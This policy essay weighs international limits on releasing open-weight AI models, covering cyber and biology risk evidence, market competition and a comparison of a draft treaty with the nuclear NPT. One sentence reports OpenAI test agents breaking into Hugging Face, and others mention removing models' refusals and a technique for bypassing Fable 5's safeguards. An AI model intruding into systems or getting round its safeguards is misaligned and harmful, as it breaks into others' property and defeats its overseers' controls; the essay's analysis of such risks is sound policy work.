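AISI also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months from the two tests. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier.

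Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar measurements by Epoch, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability.

| Who measured | When | What | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months (about 7 index points) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (8 index points) |
| AISI | During 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
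| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't establish a steady trend. AISI's gap narrowed while Epoch's general gap grew slightly, and the two groups use different tests. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a good score there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the closed models can do. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3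 then overtook GLM-5.2. But in the joint British and American test, which used 41 flaws from the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, The Decoder reported.

### The cyber example two years later

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on its cyber index, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test, not the evidence of criminal use that Kapoor and colleagues looked for in their fourth step, but it casts doubt on their assumption that stronger models would leave the balance between attackers and defenders roughly unchanged. Their low estimate of the risk was reasonable in 2024, but it needs redoing for models with this ability.

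Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper models. But those prices are for models on someone else's servers, where the host may notice what a customer is doing, so an attacker who wants privacy has to find hardware to run the model on.

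Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that running and adapting the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This obstacle shrinks with time, however. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

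### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has a more direct test of what AI adds beyond internet access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

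The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

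Objectors can fairly cite this trial as evidence against the claim that a chatbot gives a beginner the skills of a virologist. It can't support much more than that, because so few people finished and it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested novices, and people with scientific training may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking it useful questions.

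The trial also did not compare open models with closed ones. Hong and colleagues used closed models with the safety classifiers switched off, which is roughly what a user of an equally capable open model would have. If open models trail closed ones by a few months, they had probably reached the tested models' level by early 2026. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about open models of that strength, but Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

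### What a developer gives up by publishing

Advocates of limits argue that even a small measured risk should count for more when nobody can undo the release that creates it. A company can delay publication and still release the weights later, but after release it can't recall them, stop users from removing their safeguards or monitor their use.

The developer also loses the ability to repair its mistakes in every copy of the model. A company that keeps its weights private can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open model works only where others choose to install it, so a flaw in a popular model can persist in many products built on it. They conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities should have stricter triggers for open models, because developers can't count on later controls to reduce the risk.

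Tse and colleagues have little reason to exaggerate the problem. Tse and several others work for Concordia AI, a safety organization, but the rest work for Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They also say the benefits of openness are substantial, and they cite the international safety report's view that those benefits may outweigh the added risk. They call for more cautious releases but not for a ban.

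### Closed models get there first

Objectors reasonably reply that if open models trail by four to seven months, every dangerous capability exists first in a closed model, and a release limit would restrict only the developers who caught up. Closed models also cause incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

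Whether this makes the danger "the same" depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If attackers can easily get a closed model to help them, publishing a similar model half a year later gives them little new. If the safeguards mostly hold, few attackers can use the capability until somebody publishes it, so publication adds a lot of danger. Kapoor and colleagues were right to warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, but imperfect filters still stop some people, and companies can close the accounts of attackers they catch.

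The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes a short window in which those with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Without a release limit, the window closes after a few months, whether or not hospitals and small firms have fixed their systems. A limit could keep it open longer, but only until a laboratory somewhere leaked or published a comparable model.

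The reply does almost nothing to weaken the case for a training cap, which would stop closed laboratories too. Tse and colleagues found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes loss of human control more likely than closed release does. If they are right, the case for a release limit aimed at superintelligence is weaker, but the MIRI draft's case for a cap is unaffected.

### Who should have to prove what?

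Published weights can't be recalled, so limits that wait for evidence of harm come too late, though waiting is sensible for products that a company can recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may pass useless rules if they act early or allow serious harm if they wait.

Still, *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by early 2026. If the models of 2024 had made catastrophes easy, somebody would probably have caused one by now, so the absence is decent evidence about those models. The paper therefore goes too far when it warns that the absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", though it is poor evidence about a model that can do things the 2024 models could not.

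The drafters' rule, "act before an irreversible step", has the opposite weakness, since every release is irreversible, including the release of a model too weak to hurt anyone. Suppose a government can delay a release for six months of testing. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that testing would reveal it in time, *H* the harm that the release would then cause, and *B* the benefit that users lose by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

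*p* × *q* × *H* > *B*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *q* at one half, the harm would have to be more than 200 times the lost benefit. A pandemic would easily meet that condition, but a modest increase in phishing might not. If *H* is human extinction, almost any *p* above zero is enough, and the rule would forbid even releases that no reasonable person worries about. The drafters therefore need evidence about *p*, however large the harm. They need more evidence for a permanent ban than for a delay, because *B* grows with every year that people go without the model.

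Regulators could restrict a model's release on evidence that it has a dangerous capability, without waiting for evidence that it has caused harm. Because open models trail closed ones, a dangerous capability will usually appear in a closed model months before an open developer can match it. NTIA suggested using the leading closed models as a warning sign. Testers could then examine the open model before its release, with its safeguards removed. Objectors would get the evidence they ask for, and regulators could act before the weights were published. This would fail if closed companies denied testers access, if testing took longer than the lag between closed and open models, or if an open developer reached a dangerous capability first.

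### Evidence that would move each side

For biology, the most useful new evidence would come from a larger version of the laboratory trial, using current models. By a standard calculation, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many per group as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success relative to the internet group. It should also include a third group using closed models with their filters on. If people with unfiltered models did much better than this third group, objectors would have to concede that publication adds danger. If the results were equal, advocates of a release limit would lose much of their case in biology, at least for novices.

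In cybersecurity, investigators could look for attacks that depended on an open model after closed ones had refused to help. Objectors would find a series of such cases hard to dismiss. But a release limit would prevent little if criminals were getting the same help from closed models, or if defenders routinely used the time before open models caught up to fix the flaws that new closed models exposed.

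## Would a limit protect the largest AI companies from competition?

A limit on publishing weights could prevent some attacks and still do damage, because it would spare a few companies their cheapest competitors. Open-source developers and their allies have raised this objection since 2023, when companies and researchers began proposing licences for AI models. It has four steps:

1. *A limit takes free substitutes off the market.* Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the best models.
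2. *Complying costs small developers the most.* Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, writes that having to apply for permission makes it "even harder to compete with entrenched players".
3. *Buyers come to depend on a few sellers.* Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in one model could expose thousands of apps built on it, and that every employer using the same model might reject the same job applicant.
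4. *Economic power becomes political power.* If people get most of their information through one company's secret model, Howard argues, the company can shape what they believe. He thinks the groups that control such models could become more powerful than any state.

Both texts discuss licences to train models, mostly under national or European law, so their arguments need some adapting to a treaty that limits publication. A treaty would strengthen the objection in one respect. If only the United States banned releases, closed companies would still compete with Chinese open models, but if every country obeyed a limit, nobody could release the weights of a new model that rivals the strongest closed ones.

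Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments could not enforce controls on training, which seems to contradict the claim that controls would create a monopoly. Howard answers that honest competitors would obey while thieves and well-funded groups got hold of the models anyway. That is possible, but a rule protects incumbents less as more people evade it.

### What free substitutes do to prices

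The effect of open models on prices is the best-measured part of the argument. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. During 2025 the number of companies running models for customers grew from 27 to 90. Most served open models, and some models had more than 20 hosts. An open model cost about 90 percent less than a closed one with similar benchmark scores.

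*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined who sold AI models on OpenRouter, and at what price, between May and September 2025. Sixteen companies hosted the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). It doesn't prove that competition lowered prices, since small models are cheap to run and may also attract more hosts.

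Nagle and Yue estimate that users of open models would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. That is only 1.0 to 3.5 percent of a market they put at $35.1 billion. But the estimate holds closed models' prices constant, and companies with fewer rivals might raise them. Nobody has measured what they would charge if open models disappeared. Closed models took about 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter. If the rest of the market is similar, a 10 percent price rise would cost their customers over $3 billion a year, assuming they bought as much as before.

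Supporters of open models tend to quote a larger number from the same paper. For example, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, cites the $25 billion that customers would have saved in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better. Most didn't switch, so a limit would mainly remove potential savings, not current ones. The smaller estimate is more credible because it runs against the interest of Nagle's employer, the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

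### How much of the market open models hold

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share rose until August 2025 and then fell, never reaching 30 percent. OpenRouter's data may overstate the use of open models, because it carries less than 1 percent of the market and attracts customers who like to try different models. But the data also leaves out people who run models on their own machines, which could make the use of open models look lower than it is.

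Customers also seem to care less about price than objectors assume. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. However, it compared models of different quality, and cheaper models are often weaker. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model and found that a 1 percent price cut was associated with slightly more than 1 percent more use. So competition is strong between companies that run the same open model, and apparently much weaker between open and closed models.

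Download figures make open models look more important. Alibaba's Qwen family passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to Ramaswamy and Perault. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in July 2025, five of the site's ten most downloaded text-generation models were general-purpose models less than a year old. But download counts are a poor measure of customers, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times and some people never run what they download. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that there are few studies of what these models contribute to the economy.

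### The cost of permission

The claim about compliance costs is a prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate what a licence would cost a small developer compared with a large one. But their worry is easy to illustrate. They put the cost of training Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, at under $1 million. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost another $1 million. That would at least double the cost of Falcon but add only 1 percent to the $100 million that Howard thought a company needed to train a leading model. The real cost of compliance could be far lower, and a release limit with a high threshold would exempt a model like Falcon.

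The MIRI draft would not exempt Falcon. Its developers used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days, which at full speed comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run of that size. The developer would also have to keep its chips in a declared facility and give 14 days' notice before moving them. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many such runs. But the draft would not protect its biggest projects from competition, because it bans them.

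Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. Howard expects people who want power to seek posts on any board that decides who may build the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor saw capture already under way in 2023 and predicted that licensed companies would dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

Some of the largest companies did ask for licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Altman called on Congress to create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president soon said much the same. The charge that such rules would protect the largest companies has come up repeatedly since. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial on the July letter, objects that Anthropic's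 preferred remedies "favour whoever already owns the compute". Bolt (2026) made a similar accusation in September in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, on the conservative site Townhall.

A company can ask for a rule both because it is worried and because the rule would help it, and the request alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. The companies' later conduct doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and both OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, which they would be unlikely to do if they were determined to have open weights outlawed.

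The MIRI draft would make it easier for a company to block a rival through regulatory capture, because either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse a training run. The company would need influence over only one government. To get an exemption for itself, it would need both governments to agree.

### Dependence on a few sellers

Most business customers already depend on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their requests to one. Nagle and Yue found that customers stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. They suggest that habit, trust, switching costs and reluctance to use foreign models may explain this, but they could not separate their effects.

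A release limit wouldn't create customers' dependence on closed AI companies, but it would make that dependence harder to escape. If a closed company raises its prices or withdraws a model, its customers have to switch to a different model and perhaps rebuild their products. A customer using an open model can move the same model to another host or to its own computers.

There are few sellers, but none leads the market for long. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the OpenRouter market at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. This turnover limits any one company's power over its customers, and much of it comes from competition among companies that sell closed models.

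The claim that economic power would lead to political power is almost entirely a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study suggesting that the opinions a chatbot expresses can influence its users. It doesn't follow that a company would use this influence deliberately, or that it could do so without anyone noticing. Howard's larger claim about groups more powerful than states depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was when he wrote.

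### Three developers under two rules

The easiest way to see how far the objection applies to each kind of rule is to compare three imaginary developers. A closed laboratory has trained its best model with 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it. An open-weight company has published a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-R1 took. A university group trains models with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and adapts models that others have published. In this example, the release limit covers models as capable as the open-weight company's next one, and the training cap is the one in the MIRI draft.

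| Developer | Under a release limit | Under a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Trains and sells new models as before | Cannot train a successor, but can go on selling its old model |
| Open-weight company | Can train its next model and sell access, but not publish it | Can train and publish new models with up to a quarter of the computation it used before |
| University group | Can publish its own small models, but gets no stronger ones to adapt | Needs inspectors' approval for its usual training runs, but can still make small changes to old published models |

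Under a release limit, a closed laboratory would lose only the option of publishing its weights, while an open-weight company would have to become a closed one. Dozens of hosts now distribute the open-weight company's models without being asked. Under the limit, it would have to find its own servers and customers, and most of those customers already have a supplier and rarely switch. The hosts could keep running the old models, but these would quickly become outdated. On Epoch AI's general index, open models were about four months behind closed ones in May 2026. If closed laboratories kept improving at the same pace and nobody published anything better, the best open model would be about 28 months behind after two years. The objection that a limit would entrench the largest companies is strong here, and it gets stronger every year the limit lasts.

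Under the training cap, the closed laboratory can't build the successor model that its investors are paying for. It can train its old model further, but each run can use only a thousandth of the model's original computation. Since the leader has stopped, the free models already in circulation stay about four months behind, and their hosts can keep undercutting its prices. The cap would hurt all three developers, and because it would cancel the largest company's next product, it is hard to describe as favoring that company.

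The cap might still hinder daily work most at the university group. Its researchers' job is to invent new techniques, but their usual runs could use only approved ones.

### Who makes the open models

Supporters of limits can reply that open models also come from a small group of large companies. Nagle and Yue looked for open models that beat popular closed ones on both price and quality, and a few models accounted for many of the matches, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and OpenAI. Demirer and colleagues count 85 organizations offering models by December 2025, up from 43 in January, but their definition includes some that only modify other developers' models. A startup that adapts Qwen still depends on Alibaba to pay for the next version and publish it.

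This reply is correct about who trains the models. Publishing weights doesn't give anyone the chips, data or staff to train a frontier model, and a company that publishes this year may stop next year. But once one company publishes a model, twenty hosts can compete to offer it, and the company can't take it back. NTIA relied on this kind of effect when it wrote that open weights would "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", a line that Ramaswamy and Perault quote with approval. Open weights spread control over running and adapting models, which benefits buyers even if nobody new can train one.

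### Control by one to ten people

Scher and colleagues respond that having no limit could itself concentrate power. If nobody stops the race to superintelligence, they expect a private company to build it, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If the company kept the system under control, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would hold power that nobody could take back. They argue that a halt would give governments time to set up institutions first. The number is a guess, and the scenario requires a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which the same researchers think is unlikely with present methods.

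Howard fears much the same outcome, but he wants to prevent it by opening the models. His own reasoning makes that remedy doubtful. He argues that people with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can. If so, a laboratory that keeps its newest model private will pull further ahead, and publishing older models may not help the others catch up. Weights are also of limited use without chips to run them on. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, and a volunteer with the same weights can't run nearly as many copies of the model as the companies that own the data centers. Openness would prevent this concentration only if the leading companies published their best models promptly, and the July letter doesn't ask them to.

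The objectors' better answer is that a halt would preserve the advantages companies hold on the day it begins. Companies with large data centers could keep them, under monitoring, and use them to sell existing models. They would also keep the data they have collected from users, which Howard considers one of Google's main advantages, and the customers who rarely switch. In 2025, new models displaced the market leaders. The MIRI draft would stop most such models, as well as much of the research that might let a newcomer do more with less computation. A new company could train with at most 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the imaginary closed laboratory had already used.

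This answer is weaker than it first appears, but it has some force. The published models would remain available, and a product that has stopped improving is easier to undercut than one that gets better every few months. Customers would also have years to discover that a cheaper model was good enough. Governments could do more, for instance by regulating prices or making companies license their old models to competitors, but the draft doesn't provide for either. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might keep the halt in place until they have dealt with concentrated power, though an objector could fairly reply that this would also prolong the freeze.

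Control of a superintelligence by ten people would be worse than a permanent lead in selling today's models. That lead is a commercial advantage, and governments have long experience of restraining monopolies, but they have no experience of restraining a small group with a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the race is at all likely to end with so few people controlling a superintelligence should prefer the freeze. For someone who thinks that outcome very unlikely, the freeze protects existing companies and gives the public little in return.

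None of this supports a limit on releases alone. Closed laboratories could continue the race that Scher and colleagues want to stop, with fewer competitors and more revenue to spend on it. Such a limit would therefore entrench the largest companies now, and a few people in one of them could still end up in control.

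## Would a limit divide states into haves and have-nots?

Most countries have no company in the race for advanced AI. Which foreign government controls the best models matters more to them than which firm builds those models. Objectors fear that an international limit would write their dependence on foreign governments into law, with a few states running the strongest models and the rest applying for access. Diplomats have argued for almost sixty years over a similar complaint about the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), from which the MIRI draft openly borrows.

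### The bargain behind the nuclear treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members by date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. No later test can move a country into that group. The members exchanged these promises:

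- *Article I.* The five will not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them.
- *Article II.* All other members will not receive or build them.
- *Article III.* Those other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five have no such duty, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.
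- *Article IV.* Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those who can help others with it should do so.
- *Article VI.* All members will negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament.

The have-nots thus gave up the bomb at once, in return for help with reactors and a promise of disarmament that had no deadline.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since because it lets states that already had nuclear weapons keep them but forbids other members to acquire them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, defended the later tests in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

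Many signatory states complain that the five have not met their obligations under Article VI. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The world had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts since then on their own or through treaties with each other, and the last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

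In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. It took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so in practice some states still have nuclear weapons while the treaty's members are forbidden them.

NPT members meet every few years to review the treaty and can adopt a final document only by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, as WTOP News reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Negotiators had already removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START. The Japanese agency Jiji Press, in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), attributed the failure to differing views on disarmament. That may be too simple, since Goodman (2026),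 in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that single regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. The chair did not say who blocked the consensus. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over all the main parts of the treaty's bargain (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses).

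### What the MIRI draft borrows

Scher and colleagues modeled the preamble of the MIRI draft on the NPT's, including the idea that members should share a technology's benefits while avoiding its dangers. They quote the NPT's Article I, in which the nuclear powers promised only not to help others get the bomb, as a precedent for their own. Parties to the MIRI draft would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence.

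The draft sets one training cap for all its members, so the United States and China would accept the same limit as Kenya or Norway, though the first two would start with all the votes on its council. The sharpest division is between members and non-members. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between members and of denial for sales to outsiders. Outsiders would also need special authorization to buy other chips made with 28-nanometer technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones.

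The draft controls chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. A sale from one member to another would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would weigh the risk of the buyer later leaving the agreement. A country that joined without a chip industry could therefore buy chips, but it could import the machines to make them only if both rivals agreed.

The draft also creates a cut-off date, though Scher and colleagues don't call it one. Companies could keep the large models they had already trained, but a country that started later would have to stay under the cap. The day the agreement took effect would work much like January 1, 1967, except that a latecomer could still use an old model if its owner published it or sold access.

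A limit on release alone would resemble the NPT more closely, but would have no equivalent of Article VI. States with closed laboratories could keep building stronger models for their own companies and armies without even promising to stop.

### Models that no supplier can switch off

Published weights are the main way for a state without a frontier laboratory to get capable AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. A ministry can download a model, run it on its own machines and keep running it after a dispute with the United States or China. It can also adapt the model to a language that foreign companies don't find profitable to support. Under a release limit, the ministry would have to choose between weaker models, old ones and a subscription to a foreign service.

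Andreas Prins, who runs "sovereign solutions" at the open-source software company SUSE, gives the commercial version of this argument in Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital*. He says executives who used to rush to adopt American models now think they probably don't need the newest one. They want a model they can control, on their own premises, with software they can inspect. SUSE profits when customers think this way, and Prins was discussing European dependence on American suppliers, not a treaty. But his argument applies to a release limit with little change, because a limit would leave the same customers with the same suppliers.

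Weights alone don't make a country independent, because it also needs chips to run them. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 35 of them to hold all 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 in the chips' own memory. That is more than twice as many as the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. A government that stayed out of the agreement could download the weights, but members would normally refuse to sell it the chips to run the model at full speed. It could still run smaller published models on computers it already had.

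### The suspension of June 2026

A US government order on June 12, 2026, tested the fear that a foreign government could cut off access to AI models. It required Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

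Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department had acted through a private letter requiring US permission before any foreigner used the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Officials were worried about a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

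The department eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. It restored Mythos 5 only for vetted American organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which relays a report by BankInfoSecurity.

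A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue that access to the strongest models now depends on where people live and which passport they hold. They note that the Commission acknowledged in a plan published on July 7 that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the European Union, and that opaque processes often determine who can use them.

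The suspension confirms the objectors' central claim, since a government cut off its allies from a closed model within hours. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The claim that this does serious harm has less support so far. Prins concedes that the damage was small because the models were too new for companies to have built important services on them. He thinks it would have been much greater three to five months later. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models or another company's. However, a second American supplier offered limited protection. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its new model only to partners the administration had approved.

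Published models were not a complete substitute either, because they trailed the best closed ones by several months. A company that switched would have gained control but lost some capability. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written during the shutoff, found that European businesses mostly put performance ahead of sovereignty. By October, though, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, saw the brief shutoff as increasing Europe's desire for its own AI.

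European researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin told journalists that Europe should develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers, because nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights. His warning weakens the objectors' case, because developers can stop releasing weights even without a treaty.

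### Uranium, chips and weights

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways, and not all of them favor the same side. A state that gives away plutonium has less of it, and inspectors can weigh what is left, whereas a laboratory can give its weights to a hundred governments and still keep them. Withholding a model is therefore harder to justify than withholding a scarce material, since the owner would lose only its lead and its sales by sharing it. Inspectors also can't count the copies of a file. Both points help objectors to a release limit. But drafters can use the same fact to argue for a training cap, since never creating a dangerous file is the safest course if nobody can take it back.

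Chips fit the nuclear comparison much better. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium that splits easily. Most power reactors use uranium with a share below 5 percent and a typical bomb uses about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both. The chips in a data center can likewise run a model for customers or train a new one. Scher and colleagues note that one company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that another, TSMC, has about 90 percent of the market for making the chips themselves. They compare their monitoring to the IAEA's, which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. The resemblance helps the drafters because inspectors can find and count chips.

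Countries have also long argued over access to nuclear technology. Article IV of the NPT gives every member a right to use it peacefully, but after India's 1974 test the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what they sold, and they are especially reluctant to sell enrichment equipment. The MIRI draft would treat chip-making machines in much the same way. It would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, so a country without a chip industry would have little chance of catching up.

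Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and an inspector with the right instrument can tell it from weapons material. Model weights cannot be divided into civilian and weapons grades. The file that helps a doctor interpret a test result may also help someone misuse a pathogen, and users can remove the model's refusals. Drafters can reasonably conclude that no laboratory can publish a strong model and be sure that it will serve only civilian purposes. But objectors can reply that, for the same reason, the have-nots would give up more under a release limit than they did under the NPT. They gave up nuclear weapons but kept their power stations, whereas a release limit would deny them a model's civilian uses along with its dangerous ones.

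Five states already had the bomb by the NPT's cut-off date, whereas nobody has a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore also cite the international protocol against blinding laser weapons, which binds every party equally and was meant to stop a new kind of weapon before it spread. By that comparison, their agreement looks fairer than the NPT, since no member would be allowed to have a superintelligence. The comparison does not hold for today's frontier models, which a few countries have and would keep.

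### What the have-nots would get in return

Supporters of a treaty can reply that have-nots would share in the benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest that a coalition could attract members with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but their articles on training and chips don't make this an obligation. A member may buy chips if it can afford them and finds a seller, but it isn't entitled to any. Article VI would let the council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to replacements and "modest expansion". If it did, a country that started with few chips would probably continue to have few. Article IV of the NPT at least commits members to help others where they can, with special regard for developing countries.

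Another reply is that states could use computing power in monitored data centers. Members could run existing models on these chips, and outsiders could rent them, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could end this if necessary. These conditions should worry anyone who lost access to Fable 5. Article VII of the draft lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the council disable chips in any member state when it could not verify compliance.

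The United States and China would both have to agree to use it, so neither could act alone as Washington did in June. A country on good terms with one of them would be safer than it is now with an American subscription, but a country that had offended both would have no alternative.

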